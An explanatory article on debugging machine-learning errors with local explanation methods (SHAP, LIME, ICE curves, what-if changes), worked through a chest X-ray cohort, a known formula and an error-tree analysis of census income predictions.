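# Using local explanations to find out why a model makes particular errors

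## Wrong predictions and the local explanations used to examine them

A machine-learning model is a function that a training procedure has fitted to many examples. It takes a new input, such as a chest X-ray or a person's answers to a census form, and returns a prediction. Some predictions are wrong, and developers can rarely find out why by reading the model's numerical parameters, since a modern model may have millions of them. They instead use post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that they compute after training, without changing the model. A post-hoc explanation is local if it covers the output on one input rather than the model's overall behaviour. Three common kinds are feature attribution, individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves and what-if changes to the input.

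A screening model might score a chest X-ray as healthy when the patient has a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Someone who asks why the model got this wrong may want to know which parts of the image the score depended on, or what defect in the training data, the model or the image file led to the error. A developer may mostly want to know what to change so that errors like this one stop.

Researchers have worked with all of these meanings, often under the same word. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the first. It treats an explanation as a claim about behaviour that an experiment on the input can test, and excludes both the model's internal computation and the training data behind the behaviour. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) focuses on defects, which it calls bugs and sorts by whether the fault lies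 in the training data, the model's parameters or the input at test time. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision problem in which the developer's action is to produce a repaired model and the payoff is that model's accuracy on new test data.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose the low score depended on the absence of a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. The cause could be too few untreated patients in the training set or careless labels for those it included, and these problems need different fixes. A change that corrects the output also doesn't always fix the model. Painting a drain into the image might raise the score, but it would leave the model unchanged.

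The local explanations above show only how a model's output depends on its input. Other methods score training examples or the model's internal components, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. A developer who uses a local explanation to identify a defect or choose a repair is making an inference.

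### From one error to an error cohort

A model f takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). The label y is the answer that the dataset records as correct, and a loss L(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction is. In classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss over a test set is the error rate. For numerical predictions, the usual loss is the squared difference (f(x) − y)², so a prediction can be more or less wrong.

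A model can have a low overall error rate and still do badly on one group. If group g makes up a share p_g of the data and has error rate e_g, the overall error rate is the sum of p_g × e_g over all groups. A group that makes up 2% of the data, and on which the model is wrong half the time, adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate. In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), a study of models that inflect Japanese verbs, two systems reached about 98% accuracy overall, with errors concentrated in rare classes of verb.

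An error cohort is a group of inputs, defined by shared properties, on which the model errs more often than elsewhere. The Japanese study measures the imbalance by dividing the group's share of the errors by its share of the data. For error rates, this equals the group's error rate, e_g, divided by the overall rate. A ratio above 1 means the group has more than its proportional share of the error. In *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning* (2024), a single decision tree identified a cohort with 13.5% of the data and 18.22% of the error, a ratio of about 1.35. The threshold for counting a group as an error cohort is a choice. *iSEA* (2022), a tool for language-model errors, requires an error rate above that of the whole test set, at least 5% of the data, and a significance test, because a search through enough small groups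 will find some with high error rates by chance.

The pneumothorax example comes from Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a published type of X-ray model and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. He then labelled which pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, and the team compared the model's AUC on the two groups. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure mostly reflected the easier group, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. Detection matters less for that group, since those patients were already being treated.

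The radiologist found this cohort by eye, and no existing label would have revealed it. According to *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the usual practice when subgroup labels are missing is to break results down by recorded data such as age and sex. That breakdown could easily miss a drain. Automatic clustering sometimes helps. When Oakden-Rayner's team grouped the pneumothorax images by the model's internal features, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate images with metal hardware from the rest (29% against 26%).

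Even when a cohort is well established, the cause of its errors remains uncertain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected a performance gap between scans with and without drains for three reasons: scans with drains were more common, a drain is easy to see, and the labels on those scans were better. Only the second reason directly concerns the model's use of the drain.

### Where an error can come from

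Sometimes the prediction is fine and the label is wrong. Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020), in *TACRED Revisited*, examined a widely used dataset for relation extraction, the task of deciding what relation a sentence states between two named things. They ran 49 models and picked out the test examples that at least half of them got "wrong". Trained annotators changed the label on 49.9% of these, against 8.9% in a control group of easy examples. One sentence reported a man's arrest at Havana airport, and the crowd workers had labelled Havana as his place of residence. With the corrected labels, the models' average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) rose from 62.1 to 70.1, and nobody had touched a model. The half that needed relabelling is not an estimate for the dataset as a whole, since the team went looking for suspicious cases. But a developer who starts from a list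 of errors is looking at just such a selection. (Wrong labels in the training set are a different matter: they can teach a model something false.)

The input can be corrupt. A value may be missing, a file may be garbled, or a height may be in metres when the model uses centimetres. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning, and five mentioned missing entries or labels as a problem in their data.

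A spurious signal is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. If every bird in the training photographs appears against blue sky, a model can do well by detecting sky, but this fails for birds photographed on the ground. The chest drain is a subtler case because it does indicate a pneumothorax, but one that a doctor has already found.

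A group may also have too little training data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a useful way to think about this. For squared loss, a group's expected error splits into three terms:

expected error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that would remain even for the best possible prediction from the available features. The other two terms describe what would happen if the model were trained many times on different samples of data. Bias is the squared gap between the average of those models' predictions and the best possible one, and variance is how far the individual models' predictions scatter around their average. High variance in a group calls for more examples from that group, and high bias calls for a more flexible model. High noise calls for new variables, because neither more examples nor a more flexible model will reduce it.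 Developers can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data, but noise and bias are hard to estimate when inputs have many features. Chen and colleagues therefore also plot each group's error against the size of the training set and extrapolate the curve to predict how much the error would fall with more data.

A model may receive an input unlike anything in its training data, as when a dog breed classifier is given a breed it wasn't trained on. It still returns an answer, and that answer may look normal.

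Finally, the outcome may not have been predictable from the features at all. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed families after hundreds of researchers had tried to predict their children's grade averages at age 15, using 12,942 survey responses from birth to age 9 as features. For a boy the study calls Charles, the best model predicted 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. During the term in question, he had been attending his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.

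Lundberg and colleagues write the expected squared error as

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The first term is the spread of outcomes among people with identical features. This is the irreducible error, called noise above, which no learning method can lower. The second is the learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for such people. A single case can't show how much of a miss comes from each, and 3.15 may have been a poor estimate even for children with Charles's history. Still, the basement came after the last survey the model had access to. Error is also irreducible only relative to a set of features, as Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, so better measurements may reduce it later.

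If the label is wrong or the outcome is unpredictable, the model may have no defect to find, but an explanation method will still produce an explanation.

### Attribution, ICE curves and what-if changes

Feature attribution assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. For an image, the numbers usually form a heat map over the pixels. Two well-known families are SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to many subsets of the others, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near the input. Many attribution methods compare the input with a baseline, which is either a reference input or a distribution of inputs.

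An ICE curve shows how the model's output for one input would change if only one feature changed. The developer holds everything else fixed, runs that feature through a range of values and plots the output. For Charles, one could vary the family's income from low to high and watch the predicted grade. The curve may rise, stay flat, or jump at some threshold. An attribution would not show this shape because it gives only one number per feature.

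In a what-if perturbation, the developer chooses a change to one or more features of an input, then runs the model again to see whether the output changes. This is useful for testing a specific suspicion, such as that the score would drop without the drain. A related technique searches for a counterfactual example, a changed input (usually with as small a change as possible) on which the model gives a different, specified output.

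In their usual form, all three use the model's outputs but don't use the label y. An attribution for Charles could correctly list the survey answers that pushed the prediction up to 3.15, but it would contain nothing about the basement, and it would look much the same if 3.15 had been right.

### From a wrong prediction to a checked repair

A developer who wants to get from an error to a repair can work in five steps:

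1. Find the cohort, if there is one, to which the error belongs.
2. Explain single cases from it with local tools.
3. Form a hypothesis about what the output depends on and which defect lies behind it.
4. Test the hypothesis by changing inputs or training data.
5. Make the repair and check it on fresh data.

Microsoft, whose debugging dashboard combines several of these tools, has a coarser version with three stages: identify, diagnose and mitigate.

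The analysis starts with a cohort of errors because a single error may be a fluke or the result of a bad label. When Alt and colleagues suspected that some property of a sentence was misleading the models, they collected every example with that property, including the ones the models got right, because a property found in most of the errors may also be found in most of the successes.

At step three, an explanation serves as a hypothesis about the error, and that hypothesis shapes what people do next. Nguyen and colleagues also surveyed 31 model developers, showed them specific errors and asked how they would fix them. The developers' proposals followed their hunches about the cause. For example, those who blamed a lack of variety in the training images often wanted to collect or generate more. If the hunch is wrong, they spend money on the wrong data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous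 Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an interpretation can support debugging only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. A heat map that is bright around the drain doesn't meet that standard until someone draws a testable prediction from it, such as that removing the drain will lower the score.

Researchers can test how good a hypothesis an explanation supplies only when they have something to compare it with, such as a model with a known formula, a fault they planted themselves, or a classifier that was later used at a different hospital.

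Step four can take little work, as in an error that Karvonen and colleagues describe. Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, had to explain a short program containing a function that picks a random whole number, with two parameters named max and min. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. One hypothesis was that the parameter names caused the error, since "max" was not in fact the maximum. When the investigators renamed the parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. Other names that suggest a range, such as upper and lower, also produced the error, while neutral names suppressed it. This is strong evidence that the output depended on the parameter names. It doesn't show what in the training data produced the habit, and renaming the parameters changes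 the program without fixing the model.

Step five uses fresh data because a repair may work only on the cases that prompted it. The fresh data should also include inputs from outside the cohort, because retraining on altered data can change how the model behaves on those inputs too. Some of the developers in Nguyen's survey raised this concern without being asked about it.

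## One wrong prediction from a model whose formula is known

An explanation is easiest to check when the model is a short formula. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, used the following one to generate artificial data:

f(x) = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·[x3 ≥ 0]

The square bracket equals 1 if x3 is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The three features are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Goldstein and colleagues added random noise to the outputs and trained a model on 1,000 of the resulting points, but using the formula itself as the model makes the arithmetic simpler.

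The term with x1 is small. The other two terms add up to 5·x2 when x3 is zero or more and to −5·x2 when x3 is negative, so x3 determines whether increasing x2 raises or lowers the output. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

Suppose the model receives the input (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) and returns 0.1 − 4 + 8 = 4.1, but the recorded outcome is −3.9, so the prediction is too high by 8. (The formula is Goldstein's, but the input and outcome are invented for this example.) The noise in the original simulation had a standard deviation of 1, which is far too small to explain a miss of 8, so either the model is wrong about cases like this one or at least one of the four recorded numbers is wrong.

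### Dividing the prediction with Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payout is the gap between this prediction and the average prediction over the baseline.

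The calculation needs a value v(S) for every subset S of the features. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the values they have in this input and the other features vary over the baseline. With M features in total, the attribution to feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of the M features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The same value can therefore be found by adding the features one at a time, recording how much the average output changes when feature i is added, and averaging that change over every possible order.

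Three features have eight subsets. If the baseline is the whole range of the data, the values are:

| Features that keep their values | Average output v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| x1 | 0.1 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0.1 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.1 |
| x2 and x3 | 4 |
| all three | 4.1 |

The zeros for x2 and x3 have different causes. Fixing only x2 = 0.8 leaves the switch on for half of the baseline and off for the other half, so the outputs of about 4 and −4 cancel. Fixing only x3 = 0.2 turns the switch on, but x2 averages zero over the baseline, so its effect on the output does too.

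Adding x1 always raises the average by 0.1, so its attribution is 0.1. In half of the possible orders, x2 is added before x3 and doesn't change the average. In the other half, it is added after x3 and raises the average by 4, so its attribution is 2. By the same reasoning, x3 also has an attribution of 2. The three attributions sum to 4.1, which is the prediction minus the baseline average of zero.

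Lundberg and Lee require an attribution to have three properties. The first, local accuracy, is that the numbers add up. The second, missingness, is that a feature absent from the input gets zero. The third, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every subset as before, the feature's attribution doesn't fall. Lundberg and Lee show that among attributions that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values have all three properties. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the Shapley solution is unique only once the value function v is fixed, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several versions of v that researchers have used for the same task.

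The explanation can depend on how the missing features are varied. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over inputs that share the known values, so if x2 and x3 were correlated, fixing one would shift the likely values of the other. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey that fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, reports that the usual software ignores such correlations. The two versions agree here because the features are independent.

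The choice of baseline matters even when the model's formula is known. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex received large attributions. When he was compared with other older men, his sex received no attribution, his age received a smaller one, and his physical activity received a much larger one.

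The attributions for the formula also depend on the baseline. If the baseline contains only inputs with x3 ≥ 0, the switch is always on, so x3 has no effect and the attributions are 0.1, 4 and 0. If it contains only inputs with x3 < 0, they are 0.1, 0 and 4. (Here x2 lowers the prediction by 4 if it is introduced before x3 and raises it by 4 if it is introduced after, so its average is zero.) Chen, Lundberg and Lee also show that an attribution against a distribution is the average of the attributions against its individual members. The equal scores of 2 for x2 and x3 are therefore averages of 4 and 0. Each of the three sets of attributions is correct for its own baseline.

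*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes SHAP interaction values, which separate what a feature does alone from what it does jointly with others. They replace the list of attributions with a table that has an entry for every pair of features. For this input, the entries for x1, x2 and x3 alone are 0.1, 0 and 0. The remaining 4 belongs to the pair x2 and x3, and the method credits half of it to each. The table would show a developer that neither x2 nor x3 does anything on its own, but not that one of them is a switch.

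The sum is short enough to do by hand only because the example has few features. Thirty features have over a billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of subsets. They chose the weights so that the solution matches the Shapley formula. For models made of decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* gives a fast algorithm for computing the exact values.

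### Fitting a line near the input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The method generates many altered copies z of the input x, runs the model on each, and picks the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L = Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z′ is a simplified version of z, such as a list of which words are present in a text. L measures how badly g matches the model's outputs, and Ω is a penalty on complexity, which keeps the explanation short. The weight π_x(z) makes nearby copies count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues use

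π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. If g is linear, its coefficients are the attributions.

Gradient attribution uses only the slope of f at x, which is what remains as the neighbourhood shrinks towards x. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, write it as ∇f(x). It gives the rate at which the output changes as each feature moves slightly. At (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) the switch is on, so f behaves like 0.2·x1 + 5·x2 and the gradient is (0.2, 5, 0). The zero for x3 is correct as a slope, since moving x3 from 0.2 to 0.19 doesn't change the output. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, prove that LIME without a penalty estimates exactly this gradient as its neighbourhood shrinks.

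With a wider neighbourhood, LIME gives a different answer. If it draws its copies evenly from the whole range of the data and fits an unpenalised linear model to the raw feature values, the coefficients can be calculated from the model's formula. The last column shows R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit reproduces.

| Width σ | x1 | x2 | x3 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
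| 0.05 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.11 | 6.46 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 3.07 | 0.30 |
| no distance weighting | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a width of 0.05, practically all the copies with non-negligible weight have a positive x3, so the switch almost never turns off and x3 looks irrelevant. At 0.5, many of the copies that carry weight have a negative x3, where the output is usually much lower, so x3 gets the largest coefficient. Without distance weighting, x2 is negative as often as positive, so the effects cancel and LIME gives coefficients of zero to the two features that produce nearly all of the variation.

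Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a model may be so non-linear, even near the input, that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user. The R² column gives this measure, and it shows that the line fits less well in the wider neighbourhoods. At 0.05 the fit is perfect, even though the output drops by 8 if x3 falls by slightly more than 0.2. R² doesn't reflect that drop because it measures only how well the line matches the model on the copies.

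The LIME software treats tables of numbers differently. By default, it sorts each numerical feature into bins, and the simple model uses only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. A copy that differs in even one bin is already some distance away, so a very narrow width gives it almost no weight, and the coefficients shrink to zero instead of approaching the gradient. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) found this with a wine classifier, where a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero. The software had an unexplained default of 0.75. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a coefficient can change sign as the width changes, so the same feature seems to raise the output at one width and lower it at another. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), some widths happen to make a coefficient zero even though the feature matters. *Looking Deeper into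 Tabular LIME* recommends large widths to avoid these problems, but in the table above, a very large width hides x2 and x3.

### Plotting the response to one feature

ICE curves show what these single numbers leave out. For the input (0.5, 0.8, 0.2), with t as the value of the feature that varies, the three curves are:

- for x1, f = 4 + 0.2·t, a nearly level line from 3.8 to 4.2
- for x2, f = 0.1 + 5·t, a straight line from −4.9 to 5.1
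- for x3, f = −3.9 when t is negative and 4.1 otherwise, a single step at zero

SHAP gave x2 and x3 the same attribution of 2, yet the output responds to them in completely different ways. Lowering x2 by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.5. Lowering x3 by 0.1 does nothing, and lowering it by 0.3 takes the output down by 8. Someone who read the equal attributions as equal sensitivity would be wrong about both features. (Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind, and recommend running the model repeatedly instead, which is what an ICE curve does.)

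Goldstein and colleagues, who introduced ICE plots, meant them mainly for drawing the curves of many inputs together. They also suggest the use made of them here, with one curve per feature for a single observation. When many curves start at different heights, it can be difficult to compare their shapes, so they define two variants. A centred ICE curve subtracts the curve's value at a chosen reference point, usually the lowest or highest value in the data:

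centred ICE(t) = f(t, other features) − f(t*, other features)

With the reference point t* at −1, the curve for x2 climbs from 0 to 10, and the curve for x3 jumps from 0 to 8. A derivative ICE curve plots the slope, which is 5 throughout for x2 and zero for x3 except at the step, where it is undefined and a numerical estimate shows a spike. On the model that Goldstein and colleagues trained, the slopes for x3 varied strongly from input to input when x3 was between about −0.025 and 0.025, which correctly located the switch.

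These variants help find interactions. If a feature doesn't interact with the others, its ICE curves are parallel, and its derivative curves all coincide. In this model, the ICE curves for x2 form a cross because the line rises for half of the inputs and falls for the other half.

Partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves. For a feature j and a dataset of N inputs, it is

PD_j(t) = (1/N) · Σ_i f(t, other features of input i)

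For x2, the rising and falling lines cancel, so the average is zero at every t. For x3, the average is also zero, because x2 is negative as often as it is positive. Both partial dependence plots are therefore flat, although x2 and x3 account for nearly all of the variation in the output. Goldstein and colleagues built the example to show this. Their plot of the trained model's partial dependence on x2 suggested no meaningful relationship, while a scatterplot of the data showed an obvious one. A developer who checked only partial dependence would probably rule out the two features that matter for this error.

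An ICE curve varies one feature at a time, so it can include combinations of values that never occur in real data. Here, though, every point on the three curves is a plausible input because the features are independent.

### Two changes that both correct the output

The ICE curves also show that the output would reach the recorded −3.9 if x2 alone were changed to −0.8, or if x3 alone were changed to any negative value. Changing x1 alone, to any value in its range, would keep the output between 3.8 and 4.2.

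Two what-if perturbations confirm this. The developer changes x3 from 0.2 to −0.2, leaves the rest alone and runs the model:

f(0.5, 0.8, −0.2) = 0.1 − 4 + 0 = −3.9

Then the developer restores x3 and changes x2 from 0.8 to −0.8:

f(0.5, −0.8, 0.2) = 0.1 + 4 − 8 = −3.9

Each change removes the error completely. Each also suggests a believable story, because a lost minus sign is a common kind of data error. Perhaps x3 was really −0.2, or perhaps x2 was really −0.8. If the developer had tried only one of these changes, the exact match with the recorded outcome would have looked like strong confirmation. (Making both changes at once brings the output back to 4.1, so the two stories can't both be true unless something else is wrong too.)

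Idé and Abe, who work on faults in industrial systems such as the energy management of buildings, describe two ways to measure a miss: vertically, as the gap between the prediction and the outcome for a given input, or horizontally, as the change in the input that would make the prediction match the outcome. They propose the horizontal distance as a measure of each feature's responsibility, and various search methods find such changes automatically. In this example, x3 has to move by just over 0.2 and x2 by 1.6, so a rule that prefers the smallest change would attribute the error to x3. But the size of the change is weak evidence of which value is wrong, because a lost minus sign can as easily shift a value by 1.6 (from −0.8 to 0.8) as by 0.4 (from −0.2 to 0.2).

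More predictions wouldn't settle it either. The formula equals 0.2·x1 plus or minus 5·x2, with the sign set by x3. So when neither x2 nor x3 is zero, reversing the sign of either one has the same effect on the output. If a faulty sensor reversed the sign of one of them in a tenth of all cases, the developer could collect thousands of predictions and outcomes and still be unable to tell whether the sensor for x2 or x3 was broken.

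The outcome may also be wrong, in which case the prediction of 4.1 may be right. Or all four numbers may be right and the model may be wrong. Suppose the switch actually turns on at x3 = 0.3 instead of at zero. The true value for this input would then be −3.9, and the model would be wrong about every case with x3 between 0 and 0.3, except where x2 is zero.

Deciding among the four takes evidence from outside the model:

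| Possible fault | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| wrong value for x3 | the original record or a new measurement gives a negative x3 |
| wrong value for x2 | the original record or a new measurement gives about −0.8 |
| wrong outcome | a second reading of the outcome gives about 4.1 |
| the model's switch is in the wrong place | all four numbers hold up, and other verified cases with x3 between 0 and 0.3 show errors as well |

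The last row is the only one where a larger set of errors helps much. If the switch is in the wrong place, the prediction is off by 10·x2 when x3 is between 0 and 0.3 and correct elsewhere, so the errors form a cohort with a clear boundary. A sensor that reverses signs would cause errors over the whole range of x3.

If a value is wrong, the developer should correct the record, find out how many other records have the same fault, and leave the model alone. If the switch is in the wrong place, the model needs to change. A developer who moved the switch to 0.3 because of a few lost minus signs would remove the error on this input but create new ones of size 10·|x2| on correctly recorded inputs in that band.

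### Attributing the error instead of the prediction

SHAP, LIME and the gradient would all have given the same numbers if the recorded outcome had been 4.1, which would have made the prediction perfect. Idé and Abe prove that explaining the miss, f(x) − y, instead of the prediction doesn't change the attributions. For SHAP, subtracting a fixed y lowers every v(S) by the same amount, and the formula uses only differences between them. For LIME, the subtraction shifts the intercept of the fitted line but not the coefficients. It also has no effect on integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a path from a reference input. The attributions for the miss of 8 are therefore still 0.1, 2 and 2.

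Squaring the miss does make a difference. *Explaining by Removing* describes an explanation method as three separate choices: how to remove a feature, which quantity to explain, and how to summarise the effects. One can keep SHAP's way of removing features and its Shapley summary, and replace the prediction with the loss. The value function becomes

v(S) = average of (f − y)² when the features in S keep their values

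with y fixed at −3.9. When no feature is fixed, this average is about 23.6. When all three are, it is 8² = 64. The Shapley formula divides the difference of about 40.4 as follows:

| Feature | Attribution of the prediction | Attribution of the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| x2 | 2 | 23.5 |
| x3 | 2 | 15.9 |

The value of about 15.9 for x3 is its average contribution over the six orders in which the features can be added. In the three orders where x3 comes before x2, it adds nothing. When it comes after x2, it adds 31.2 if x1 is still missing (one order) and 32 if x1 is already in place (two orders).

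Unlike the earlier attributions, these depend on the outcome. If the recorded outcome were 4.1, they would be about −0.6, −8.5 and −16.1, where a negative sign means that the feature reduced the loss. Loss attribution is therefore better suited to explaining why a prediction was bad.

x2 has the largest share of the error, but its lead of about 7.7 over x3 arises entirely because 0.8 is far from the middle of x2's range. Fixing x2 at that value makes the possible outputs more extreme (around 4 or −4) before the position of the switch is known, and squaring gives extreme outputs a lot of weight. The lead would be there whether the faulty value was x2, x3 or neither, so it doesn't show that x2 is the more likely of the two to be wrong. The calculation uses only the formula, the baseline and the four recorded numbers, which are identical in all the stories above, so it has to return the same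 attributions for each of them.

The starting value of 23.6 is the average squared gap between the outputs for random inputs and this one outcome. It isn't the model's usual error, which in the original simulation would be about 1, the variance of the noise. Other versions of the method start from a different value. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) compares the loss on one data point with the average loss and treats the label as a further player next to the features. In its example, a model that predicts shortness of breath from smoking and other variables, a small part of the excess loss was assigned to the label. This version at least allows for the outcome as a source of the error. A large share for the label still wouldn't show that someone had recorded it wrongly, since an unusual but correct outcome would also raise the loss.

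Loss attribution also takes more work to compute. *Explainable AI for Trees* notes that there is no simple way to convert the Shapley values of a prediction into those of a non-linear function of it, such as the squared error. Its algorithm for attributing the loss compares the input with one baseline example at a time and treats the features as independent when it fills in missing values.

The method is more informative when a fault affects many records. *Explainable AI for Trees* gives an example from monitoring a hospital model. Chen, Lundberg and Lee tried the method on a model that predicts mortality from a national health survey. They trained the model on data from 1999 to 2008, then converted body weights from 2011 onwards to pounds, although it expected kilograms. The fault was hard to see in the attributions of the prediction unless one already knew which years to compare. In the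 attributions of the loss, weight stood out as a source of error for many of the people who had died. For survivors, the fault wasn't clearly visible even in the loss attributions, because the model associated higher weight with a lower risk of death, so the inflated weights made its correct predictions more confident.

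## Income predictions on census data: from error groups to single people

A real dataset has no known formula to check an explanation against, and a model tested on it may make hundreds of errors instead of one. Microsoft's Error Analysis tool helps a developer narrow these errors down, first to a group and then to a single person. According to Microsoft (2021), the tool began as a research project in 2018, and the company used it internally before releasing it.

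Besmira Nushi, one of the tool's developers, published a worked example in *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (2021). It uses the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. Each row lists one person's features, such as age, education, marital status and weekly working hours, with a label for whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model, a LightGBM classifier, added up the outputs of only three small decision trees and misclassified 23.65% of the people in the test data.

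### How an error tree works

An error tree is a decision tree that predicts whether the model will be wrong. A developer builds one in four steps:

1. Run the model on test cases with known labels, and mark each case as right or wrong.
2. Search for the yes/no question about a feature that best separates the wrong cases from the right ones, such as whether a person has more than 12 years of education. Split the cases by the answer.
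3. Repeat the search within each of the two groups, and stop after a few levels so that every final group (called a leaf) has a short description.
4. Calculate the error rate and the error coverage of each leaf.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defines error coverage as the share of all test set errors that fall in the leaf.

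In the census example, the worst leaf contained married people with capital gains (profits from selling assets such as shares) above $4,401 and more than 12 years of education. The model was wrong about 96.77% of them. The tool also has a heatmap, which shows the error rate for each combination of values of one or two features the developer picks. Nushi's heatmap had error rates of up to 83% for people with more education, and higher rates for men than for women. But a heatmap covers only the features the developer thinks to try, and it can't describe a group like the worst leaf, which takes three features to define.

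An error rate of 96.77% looks like the obvious place to start. However, it could come from as few as 31 people, 30 of them misclassified. A test set of 5,000 people with the same overall error rate would contain about 1,180 errors, so those 30 would be only 2.5% of the total. Coverage alone is no better as a guide, because the test set as a whole has a coverage of 100%. An invented example with 1,000 people and 200 errors shows why a developer needs both numbers:

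| Leaf | People | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage | Rate × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 90% | 9% | 0.08 |
| B | 300 | 120 | 40% | 60% | 0.24 |
| C | 680 | 62 | 9% | 31% | 0.03 |

Correcting every error in leaf A would lower the overall error rate from 20% to 18.2%, while halving the errors in leaf B would lower it to 14%. Singla and colleagues rank leaves by the product in the last column, which puts B first. In their experiments, they also count a leaf only if its error rate is more than 10 percentage points above the overall rate and it covers more than 20% of the errors. A small leaf may still deserve attention first if its errors do more harm. In the census example, Nushi saves the cohort of married people with capital gains below $4,401 for further study, a much broader group than the worst leaf.

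A group's error rate is easy to confuse with its share of all errors. TomazTsql (2022), in *Advent of 2022, Day 17*, ran a later version of the tool on the same dataset and wrote that married people contributed 24.11% "of error rate". This could mean that the model was wrong about 24.11% of married people, or that they accounted for 24.11% of the errors. Nearly half of the people in the dataset are married, so under the second reading they would have a lower error rate than everyone else.

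A developer should also check a leaf by applying its description to labelled cases that weren't used to build the tree and calculating both numbers again. The algorithm picks splits because they produce very high or very low error rates on the test set, so the worst leaf's error rate is often partly due to chance. If the census errors were spread completely at random, and every group had a true error rate of 23.65%, a group of 20 people would still show an error rate of 50% or more about 0.9% of the time. A search through 1,000 such groups would find about nine of them. Chance can't plausibly explain a rate as high as 96.77%, even in a group of 31, but the rate on fresh data could be somewhat lower.

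### A model that may rarely predict a high income

In the census example, the groups with high error rates are married people with capital gains and a long education, whom one would expect to earn more than $50,000. Nushi notes that people with more than 12 years of education are a minority in the data and that most of them are high earners, whereas most people in the data as a whole are low earners.

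A likely explanation is that the model hardly ever predicts a high income. About 24% of the people in the Adult data earn more than $50,000, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be wrong about 24% of the time, and this one was wrong 23.65% of the time. Such a model's errors would be exactly the high earners, so each group's error rate would equal its share of high earners, and an error tree would just predict who earns a lot. This would account for the 96.77%, the 83% and the higher error rate among men, who are more often high earners in this dataset.

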